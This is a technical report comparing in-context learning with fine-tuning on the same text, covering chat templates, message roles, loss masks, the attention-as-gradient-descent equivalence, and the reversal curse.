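# In-context examples, fine-tuning on the same text, and the effect of message roles

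## Two ways to give a model a text, and what a message role is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to generate text. There are two ways to get such a model to take account of a particular text, such as a set of worked examples, a company's rules or a biography. The first is to put the text in the prompt, the input the model reads before it answers. When text in the prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights (the network's numerical parameters), this is called in-context learning. The second is supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further to predict the text.

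It is hard to test whether the two ways produce the same behavior, because a text is rarely moved from a prompt to a training set without other changes. Every message in a conversation has a role, a label such as system, user or assistant that marks whose message it is. Moving the text often changes its role as well as where it is stored.

### Next-token prediction and the two routes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens after an input $x$ is therefore a product,

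$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer before position $t$.

A base model has learned only to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. An instruct model, which is further trained on instructions and responses, replies that the capital is Paris.

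Call the text to be supplied $D$ and the question $x$. The two routes are then

$$\text{prompt:}\quad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$$

$$\text{weights:}\quad y \sim p_{\theta'}(y \mid x), \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{Train}(\theta, D).$$

When $D$ is given in context, it comes before the question and the model processes it again each time, so removing $D$ removes its effect. When the model is instead fine-tuned on $D$, the text is absent at question time and can affect the answer only through the change in weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.

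Training means lowering a number, the loss. For fine-tuning the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual of a common open-source training program, gives as a sum over the tokens of a training text. With one factor added for the loss mask, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Here $y$ is the whole training text, including the question. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising tokens dominate the sum. The loss mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to predict and 0 for the rest. The model still conditions on masked tokens when they appear in the earlier text $y_{<t}$, but the loss doesn't reward it for producing them. The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss, adjusts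 the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of texts. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Fine-tuning need not alter every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and $r = 16$, the addition has 131,072 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in $W$, or one in 128. The training settings change too. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate (the size of the step) of about $10^{-4}$ for such additions, whereas Lambert gives a peak of $10^{-5}$ for the ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo 2, an open model family. An experiment with LoRA is thus an experiment on a restricted kind of weight change, and its result need not carry over to full fine-tuning.

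### Roles and chat templates

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens, and that a chat is one such sequence. The programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a chat template turns the list into a single string with special marker tokens between messages.

Suppose a system message asks for short answers, a user asks "What color is the sky?", the assistant replies "It is blue." and the user then asks "And at sunset?". The widespread template that Lambert walks through turns this conversation into a single string. Each message begins with an opening marker, the name of its role ("system", "user" or "assistant") and a line break, followed by the text of the message and a closing marker. After the second question, the template adds an opening marker and the word "assistant" with nothing after them.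 The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software then stops. Hugging Face warns that without the final "assistant" cue, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Other templates use different markers, even for models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction marks and puts no label before the answer, while Zephyr-7B puts a named speaker marker before every message. Using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. A role is therefore a learned convention, and a base model may not have learned it. In a training exercise that Lambert supplies, a small OLMo 2 base model at first rambles and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates on conversations, it answers and then stops.

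With a final answer added, the conversation about the sky can serve as a training text. The usual masks for it are shown below.

| Tokens | No mask | All assistant turns | Last assistant turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and both user messages | loss | no loss | no loss |
| Markers and role names that open the assistant's turns | loss | no loss | no loss |
| "It is blue." and its closing marker | loss | loss | no loss |
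| The answer about sunset and its closing marker | loss | loss | loss |

Lambert says that both assistant-only masks are common and that masking prompts is normal practice, since the aim is to teach the model to respond, not to predict what users will type. The closing marker counts as part of the answer because the model has to learn when to stop.

The intended meaning of a role is a matter of policy. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages from end users, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The role also sets the authority of an instruction. System outranks developer and developer outranks user, while assistant messages, tool messages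 and quoted text have no authority by default. (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces an October 2026 revision, which regroups the guidance around five values.) OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match the document, so the effect of a role label on an answer has to be measured.

Not every source uses these roles in the same way. "System prompt" ordinarily means the message in the system role, usually the first, that sets standing instructions. In harmony, the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, those instructions go in the developer message, and the system message holds the model's identity, the date and similar settings (OpenAI, 2025). The harmony guide also ranks assistant messages above tool messages, whereas the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority.

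A label also doesn't prove where a message came from. OpenAI notes in the *Model Spec* that developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. This lets them present a worked example as if the model had already answered it.

In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts from Python code on GitHub, 36,916 of them from calls to a chat interface that takes role-labeled messages. Of the prompts in message form, 64% have two messages, and 96% of those pairs are a system message followed by a user message. Another 27% have a single message, which is a user message in 70% of cases and a system message in 28%. Only 4% have three messages, and the most common pattern among them, at 26%, is one system message and two user messages. Roughly 5% have more than three messages. About half of these alternate between user and assistant messages,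 the natural format for worked examples, so that format appears in roughly 3% of prompts in message form.

Basmov and colleagues infer that developers treat the system role as a fixed configuration and the user role as the slot for changing input. Their sample is narrower than "developers" suggests, because it covers only public Python files and two programming interfaces. It excludes agents that call tools in a loop, as well as turns that a chat product adds during a conversation. Still, for instructions that programmers write in advance, a system message plus a user message is the standard format, and experiments that place text in earlier assistant turns test a less common one.

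### Four versions of one question and answer

A researcher who reports giving a model the pair "What color is the sky?" and "It is blue" could have done any of four things.

In the first version, the pair is plain text, with "Question:" and "Answer:" in front of the two halves and no markers. People prompt base models this way, but it doesn't match the format of an instruct model's later training. In the second version, the pair is quoted inside a user message, perhaps after the words "Here is an example", with the new question below it. Both the question and the answer then carry the user label, and under OpenAI's rules quoted text has no authority to instruct. In the third version, the question is an earlier user turn and the answer an earlier assistant turn, so the string looks exactly as if the model had just said "It is blue." The second and third versions, and the first when used as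 a prompt, are demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. The fourth version is a training row, in which the same two messages pass through the template, no new question follows, and the prediction of "It is blue." counts toward the loss.

The last two may differ in their tokens even when their text looks identical. In the harmony format, an answer ends with one marker when it is a training target and another when it is an earlier turn in a prompt. OpenAI also tells programmers to drop the model's reasoning from earlier turns once it has given a final answer, so a training row that includes reasoning won't exactly match the same exchange in a later prompt.

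Software often makes these choices by default. According to its *Chat Templates* documentation, the testing program lm-evaluation-harness turns worked examples into alternating user and assistant turns when its chat template option is on, unless the user sets a second option to prevent this. Turning on the chat template option also removes the space before each answer. Two teams that both report "five examples in the prompt" may therefore have run different experiments.

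In training, the way a text is stored can also change which parts the model learns from, even when the template produces the same string. If a pair is stored as a prompt and a completion, Hugging Face's program by default computes the loss only on the completion. If the same pair is stored as a list of messages, the program computes the loss on every token, including the user's question, unless the programmer asks for assistant messages only.

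### What else changes between prompt and training set

A data-matched comparison is a test in which the prompt and the training set contain the same text. This removes the most obvious objection, that one model had more information than the other, but the two methods can still differ in several ways.

A prompt normally presents each example once, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for three epochs presents each one three times. At 256 examples per update, the batch size that Lambert reports for OLMo 2, this amounts to about a dozen weight updates. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the text may be hard to learn from, or a dozen small updates may have been too few. Teams commonly try several learning rates for this reason, a setting that prompting doesn't have. A comparison that used only one is weak evidence that fine-tuning failed.

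The two methods also treat order differently. A prompt presents the examples in one sequence, so the model processes the tenth with the first nine in its context. A training program usually shuffles the examples and computes the loss on each separately, so the model doesn't process any two together. Packing, which joins several examples into one training sequence to save computing time, can place earlier examples in the context of later ones.

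The role and the loss mask also tend to change together. Many training sets turn a biography that would have been pasted into a user message into a series of assistant answers, because the loss is normally computed on the assistant's messages. The model then goes from reading about a person to speaking as that person, so more has changed than how the text is stored.

People who write prompts also add instructions, such as a request to answer in the style of the examples, which training rows seldom contain. A template may add more text. The harmony system message, for example, includes a fixed sentence about the model's identity. The text that accompanies training data can affect later behavior, since a model may show the trained behavior mainly under the system prompt it had in training.

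The two methods also differ in whether the model can see the text at test time. With $D$ in the prompt, the model can copy from it, check the question against it, or treat it as an untrusted quotation. After fine-tuning, the text is no longer there to consult. An experimenter can at least roughly equalize exposures, order, labels and instructions, but not visibility, because that is what distinguishes $p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$ from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$.

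### A grid that separates format from learning

An experiment can separate the effect of format from the effect of learning only if it varies the format and the route independently. A text can reach the model by two routes, the prompt or fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and it can take at least four formats.

| Format of $D$ | $D$ in the prompt | $D$ in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no role | Raw text before the question | Training on raw documents |
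| System message | Standing text at the start of the chat | Training rows with $D$ as the system message |
| Quotation in a user message | $D$ pasted in by the user | Training rows with $D$ under the user label |
| User and assistant turns | Earlier turns of the same chat | Training rows with the answers under the assistant label |

Let $b(P, f)$ be the rate at which some behavior appears with $D$ in the prompt in format $f$, and $b(W, f)$ the rate with $D$ in the weights. A comparison within one row of the table holds format still and varies the route. A comparison within one column does the reverse. An experiment that sets a quotation in a user message ($f_1$) against fine-tuning on assistant answers ($f_2$) moves diagonally, and what it measures is a sum:

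$$b(W, f_2) - b(P, f_1) = \big[b(W, f_2) - b(P, f_2)\big] + \big[b(P, f_2) - b(P, f_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the route, and the second is the effect of the format. Two cells give only the sum of these effects. A large sum could come entirely from the format, and a sum of zero could result from two large effects of opposite sign. A third cell, $b(P, f_2)$, separates the two effects. Measuring it takes little compute because it needs no training, only another run of the test with the assistant turns in the prompt. The fourth cell shows whether format matters equally on both routes.

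The right-hand column is hard to fill because an assistant-only mask puts no loss on $D$ when $D$ is in the system or user message. The model is then trained only to predict the assistant's reply given $D$, not to predict $D$ itself. An experimenter who adds loss on those tokens changes the mask as well as the role, so a difference in results could come from either. Putting loss on every token in all four formats removes this problem, but developers of chat models mostly avoid training that way.

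The format of the test question needs the same care. Training a model on raw documents and then asking the question inside a chat template changes the format between training and testing, whereas putting the documents and the question together in one user message keeps the format the same.

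## When reading examples is mathematically the same as a training step

In a simplified setting, linear regression, a model that reads worked examples in its prompt makes exactly the same prediction as a model that has taken one training step on them. The learner's task in this setting is to predict a number $y$ by multiplying an input $x$ by an unknown weight. The result led several groups to propose that in-context learning in real language models is a hidden form of fine-tuning. Tests on pretrained models have mostly produced evidence against this, although a weaker relationship between prompts and weights holds exactly.

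### One gradient step and one attention layer

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule $y = 2x$, and start with a weight $w$ of 0. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and one step of gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction that lowers this loss:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. At $w = 0$ the errors are −2 and −4, and the sum is $(-2)(1) + (-4)(2) = -10$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the weight rises to 1, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 3.0.

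Most language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ from each token. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values weighted by their scores. Before adding them up, standard attention applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Linear attention skips the softmax, so its output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$.

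Now let each example's input be its key and its answer be its value, let the new input 3 be the query, and scale the output by 0.1:

$$0.1\,\big[\,2\,(1 \times 3) + 4\,(2 \times 3)\,\big] = 0.1\,(6 + 24) = 3.0.$$

The two predictions agree because they come from the same sum, grouped differently:

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

Training computes the bracket on the left and stores it as a weight, while attention multiplies each example by the query first, so it never forms the weight.

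*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved this equivalence for inputs and answers with many dimensions and for any starting weights. If the starting weights are not zero, the value vector holds the prediction error instead of the answer. The paper averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so the step size here would be 0.2 in its notation.

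After one step, the prediction is 3.0, well short of the true answer, 6. A second step, with errors of −1 and −2, raises the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A second attention layer has the same effect, because each layer in the construction also subtracts the part already predicted from each example's answer. This leaves answers of 1 and 2 for the second layer, which adds $0.1\,[1(1 \times 3) + 2(2 \times 3)] = 1.5$ to the prediction of 3.0.

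| Training steps, or attention layers | Weight | What remains of the two answers | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |

The construction proves only that suitable attention weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) then proved that a single layer of linear attention can do no better in context than one gradient step.

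Deeper trained networks did better than plain gradient descent, matching a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer. The match also depends on putting each input and its answer in one token, which a language model's prompt does not do. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, apparently because its first layer copied each answer next to its input. All of these networks were small and trained only on regression.

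### The extension to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the same regrouping to pretrained language models. If the softmax is dropped, the output of attention for a token with query vector $q$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\,q.$$

Here $x'_i$ is the model's internal representation of the $i$-th token of the demonstrations, $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $W_0$ is the contribution of the question's own tokens. The demonstrations add to $W_0$ a matrix that is a sum of columns multiplied by rows. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a matrix of the same form, with error signals in place of $W_V x'_i$. On this basis they described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

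The analogy is incomplete because the regrouping does not make $W_V x'_i$ in a pretrained model the error of a known loss, as the value vectors are in the regression construction. The argument therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues matched the data unusually closely when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. They gave models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters up to 32 examples, either as a prompt or as training data, using the same template, the same order and a single pass. For fine-tuning, they trained only the key and value matrices.

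Fine-tuning and prompting with examples did not perform equally well. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. The evidence for similarity was that prompting also got right 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, averaged over six datasets. High accuracy alone can produce overlap this high. On SST2 the overlap was 91.8%, about what a method that is right 92.7% of the time would reach by chance. On a harder version with five labels, the overlap was 66.7% against an accuracy of 45.0%. That is more than chance, though some questions may be easier for both methods.

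They also used cosine similarity to compare how each route changed the attention outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly 0 for random changes.

### A prompt as a rank-one change to the weights

A 2025 result removes the need to drop the softmax. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that network, $A(x)$ the attention output for a query token $x$ without the context, and $\Delta A$ the change that the context makes to this output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing the context and adding

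$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\Delta A\;A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

to $W$ leaves the block's output for $x$ unchanged, provided that $A(x)$ is not zero. The denominator is the squared length of $A(x)$. The matrix has rank one, since it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The proof takes one line. Because $A(x)^\top A(x) = \|A(x)\|^2$, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W\,\Delta A$, and so

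$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W\,\big(A(x) + \Delta A\big).$$

The right-hand side is what the feed-forward network computes when the context is present. (Real blocks also add their input to their output, which requires a further adjustment outside $W$.)

For a check in two dimensions, suppose that the context moves the attention output from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, so that $\Delta A = (1, -1)$, and let

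$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\,\Delta A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original weights with the context give $W(2, 0)^\top = (2, 6)^\top$. The patched weights without the context give $(0.5 + 1.5,\; 4 + 2)^\top$, which is also $(2, 6)^\top$.

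The patch is correct only for the token $x$. Another token $z$ might have the attention output $(1, -1)$ without the context and $(2, -1)$ with it. The correct result for $z$ is then $W(2, -1)^\top = (0, 5)^\top$, but the weights patched for $x$ give $(-1, 2)^\top$ without the context, the same as the unpatched weights.

Adding a patch made for $z$ would fix both tokens in this small example, but it would also determine the result for every other token. A token with attention output $(1, 0)$, halfway between the other two, would have to get the result halfway between theirs, $(1, 5.5)^\top$, and nothing in softmax attention guarantees this. One fixed matrix can replace the context for every token only if $W\,\Delta A$ is a linear function of $A(x)$. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all tokens, so Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single compromise patch to many query tokens.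 In a one-layer model trained on regression, the patch's error on unseen queries fell as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every position in the text and to later blocks, with a different patch for each position. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, then tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Without the prompt, the patched models gave almost exactly the same output probabilities as the unpatched models did with it. But the researchers recomputed the patches for every generated token, which required first running the model with the prompt. The patch therefore re-expresses an effect the prompt has already had and does not predict what training on the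 same text would do.

The resemblance to gradient descent is also weaker than it looks. Dherin and colleagues showed that the patches follow the form of gradient steps as tokens arrive one by one, but they noted that any sequence of added changes can take that form if the loss is chosen to fit. They recovered the ordinary squared error, and with it the regression result above, only for linear attention with particular weights.

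### Tests on pretrained language models in 2023

Two critiques from 2023 tested whether prompting a pretrained model resembles fine-tuning it. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024; first released in 2023) starts with the order of the examples. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up each example's contribution, so the order cannot matter. Swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4), for example, still gives −10. Language models do respond to the order of examples in a prompt, so in-context learning cannot be gradient descent of that kind.

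Shen and colleagues confirmed the difference in sensitivity to order on LLaMa-7B, using ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) replied that order also matters in fine-tuning when the model trains on one example at a time, and that Dai and colleagues had trained this way. Their reply limits the logical argument, but the measurement still stands because Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two training methods that can depend on order, and found that prompting was still much more sensitive.

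Shen and colleagues also found that a prompted model and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of their ten most likely next tokens than two models prompted with the same examples in different orders. This comparison is less well matched because the fine-tuned models made 200 passes over at most eight examples, which Shen and colleagues acknowledged leads to overfitting. On the news task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512. The lower token overlap is good evidence about fine-tuning to convergence on a handful of examples, but weak evidence about a single training step.

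One objection to the regression work is that it trained networks on the same task it tested, whereas language models learn from general text. Another is that the key and query matrices it constructed would have to be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMa's size, and LLaMa's actual matrices have a far smaller share of zeros.

Deutch and colleagues re-examined the similarity scores reported by Dai and colleagues, who had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. With this scaling, the subtraction doesn't fully remove the original output, and the remainder adds false similarity. For example, two unrelated random changes score 1/4 if each is large enough to double the output's length. Without the scaling, the average similarity between fine-tuning and prompting fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

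They also ran the test on a network with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Its average similarity over five datasets was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for the trained model, so this score does not indicate whether a model is learning in context. A corrected score for changes in the attention weights partly separated the two, averaging 0.15 for the random network and 0.22 for the trained one.

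Deutch and colleagues attribute the low scores to the order in which layers receive information. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the error starts at the final output and travels backward, so the change to an early layer also depends on every later one. They devised a training method without this backward flow, in which each layer predicts the next token and learns from its own error. With this method, the similarity of attention outputs to those under prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. They also pointed out that "gradient descent" had meant two things in this debate. In the regression work, the steps change a small linear model that exists only implicitly inside the network's computation, while in the work on GPT they change the network's own weights. The evidence against the GPT claim therefore doesn't refute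 the regression result.

### Fine-tuning toward the in-context activations

More recent models show the same divergence. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the attention outputs of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models after prompting with examples and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The outputs differed most in the middle layers and least in the first and last.

They then tested whether fine-tuning would work better if the model first learned to copy its in-context activations. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations as it answered with the other examples in its prompt. They then removed the examples and trained the model to reproduce those activations by minimizing the squared difference. After that, they fine-tuned it on the correct answers. (Context distillation, discussed later, trains a model to match its prompted answers instead.) The table gives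 accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples. The trained models answered without examples in the prompt.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning only | Activation matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 85.4 | 65.2 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| StrategyQA, true or false | 66.0 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
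| MATH, algebra | 60.4 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 55.3 |
| SciQ, written science answers | 37.5 | 35.0 | 6.9 | 40.8 |

Matching before fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks, but prompting still did better on three. On SST2, matching also cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.06, but on StrategyQA the gap stayed at 0.29. Results varied a good deal with the choice of the four examples, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points on SciQ after matching and fine-tuning.

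All the trained models used LoRA additions of the same size, so the difference came from the training objective and not from how much the weights could hold. The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost at right angles to those from activation matching. Models trained with activation matching and then fine-tuned kept about 39% overlap with the matching-only models, though some overlap was inevitable because fine-tuning started from those weights. When fine-tuning works less well than a prompt with the same text, the weights may still be able to hold what the prompt supplied, but training on the answers alone may not produce those weights.

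### When one route must win

In-context examples and fine-tuning can also be compared without settling how either works. One account treats both as updates to a single belief state, and this report returns to it with the experiments on biographical facts. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) instead measures both in bits and derives conditions under which one must do better than the other.

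Let $D$ be the data, $Q$ the correct answer to a test question, and $p_0(Q)$ the probability that the model gives to $Q$ without the data. Let $A$ stand for the prompt, $B$ for fine-tuning and $c$ for either. $Z_A$ is what the model computes from $D$ and keeps while it reads the prompt, and $Z_B$ is the fine-tuned weights. If route $c$ gives the answer probability $p_c(Q)$, its gain is $\Gamma_c = \log_2\big(p_c(Q)/p_0(Q)\big)$, so that doubling the probability of the right answer is a gain of one bit. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over data and questions, Chlon and Huang proved that

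$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_c] = I(Q; Z_c) + K_0 - \mathrm{dec}_c.$$

The mutual information $I(Q; Z_c)$ is how many bits knowing $Z_c$ removes from the uncertainty about $Q$. The prior repair $K_0$ is what the model can gain just by correcting its general expectations about answers, for example by learning which labels are allowed. The decoding loss $\mathrm{dec}_c$ is what the model loses by predicting less well than it could from $Z_c$. This loss is never negative, so the gain is at most the sum of the first two terms.

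Let $D_w$ be the part of the data that fits in the context window, the longest text the model can read at once, and let $C_B$ be an upper limit on the number of bits about $D$ that fine-tuning can store. Then

$$\text{the prompt must win if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_A] > \min\{I(Q; D),\, C_B\} + K_0,$$

$$\text{fine-tuning must win if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_B] > I(Q; D_w) + K_0.$$

In each case the right-hand side is the most that the other route could gain.

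Suppose a table holds eight unrelated facts, each with four equally likely answers, and a test question asks about one of them at random. The model starts with a probability of 1/4 for every answer, so $K_0 = 0$, and knowing the full table gains 2 bits per question. If only four facts fit in the window, the prompt contains the relevant fact half the time and can gain at most 1 bit on average. If fine-tuning on all eight facts gains 1.5 bits, it beats any prompt limited to that window. Conversely, a prompt that gains 1.2 bits beats any fine-tuned model that can store only 1 bit about the table.

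In a small transformer trained on regression, where Chlon and Huang could calculate every term, these conditions predicted a winner in 25 of 64 comparisons and were right each time. They rarely predict a winner in an ordinary comparison where both routes use the same data. Fine-tuning's condition can hold only if some of the data do not fit in the context window, but a text short enough to test in a prompt does fit. The prompt's condition can hold only if fine-tuning has very little storage, and the single LoRA addition described earlier could store about 2.1 million bits (131,072 numbers at 16 bits each).

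When all the data fits in the prompt, no information is left out, so fine-tuning can beat prompting by at most $\mathrm{dec}_A$, the amount the model loses by using its prompt badly. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token on Shakespeare passages that fit in the context window of GPT-2, an early language model, so GPT-2 was losing at least that much.

The same reasoning applies to message roles. When the same examples appear under the user label in one prompt and the assistant label in another, both prompts carry the same information about the answer, provided they fit in the context window. Any difference in their average gain must therefore be a difference in decoding loss.

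## New facts, reversed relations and syllogisms

Prompting and fine-tuning can give opposite results when the text states a new fact. In the best-known case, the reversal curse, a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails when a question mentions B and asks for A, but answers correctly when the sentence is in its prompt. Later experiments gave models whole sets of invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and the models usually made better inferences from the prompt. Part of the difference comes from what fine-tuning trains the model to predict, and changing that target narrows the gap even though the model still learns the facts through fine-tuning.

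### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and gave each a unique description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training set always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. For the last 30, it had both orders in separate documents. Each celebrity had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on these with loss on every token, then asked about the celebrities in new wordings. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the largest model (175 billion parameters).

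| Order in the text | Fine-tuned, same order in the question | Fine-tuned, reverse order | Sentence in the prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. That does not explain the zeros, since the fine-tuned model, when given a description, assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Reversal accuracy also stayed near zero with other training settings, with a Llama model and with a larger set of 40,000 documents. The celebrities with both orders were included to teach the model that such sentences can be reversed, but they did not help.

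The loss on a training sentence accounts for the asymmetry. For "A is B" it is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A),$$

whereas the reversed question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, which does not appear in it. Bayes' rule connects the two,

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(A)\,p(B \mid A)}{\sum_{A'} p(A')\,p(B \mid A')},$$

but a network computes each of these probabilities in a separate run, and ordinary training does nothing to make them consistent. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, calling the gradient update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and not on any later need to predict A from B. When the sentence is in the prompt, A and B are both in view, and attention can find B and copy the A beside it.

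The prompt test was also easier in other ways. Each prompt contained only the relevant sentence and three worked examples of reversal, while the fine-tuned model had to pick out one celebrity among 90 with no worked examples. To compare the two methods on the same data, the prompt has to include the whole training set.

### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Three of their four datasets were built from invented words so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining.

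| Dataset | Training text | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples with varying opening words | Whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp |
| Simple syllogisms | 69 examples with two premises each, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The correct conclusion among six possible statements |
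| Celebrities | 3,600 sentences in the design of Berglund and colleagues | The name for a description, against three wrong names |
| Semantic hierarchy | 2,200 short articles on 110 categories with invented names | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories |

The dataset's hierarchy is structured like real knowledge. Dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded. In the same way, gruds in the dataset are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony. For a held-out category, the articles stated only its parent category, and the test covered everything that follows from that fact.

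Fine-tuning ran for 200 to 1,000 updates, with 8 or 16 examples per update and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For the in-context route, the researchers joined the training documents together, put them before the question and told the model to use them. They scored both routes by likelihood, computing the probability of each candidate answer and counting the most probable one as the model's choice. The candidates did not appear in the prompt.

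The model was almost always right with the celebrity sentences in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model scored near zero. Prompting had a smaller advantage on the invented comparisons. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the simple syllogisms, but prompting did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association is enough for some syllogisms. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" a likely continuation without any logic. This shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, such as those where "some" replaces "all".

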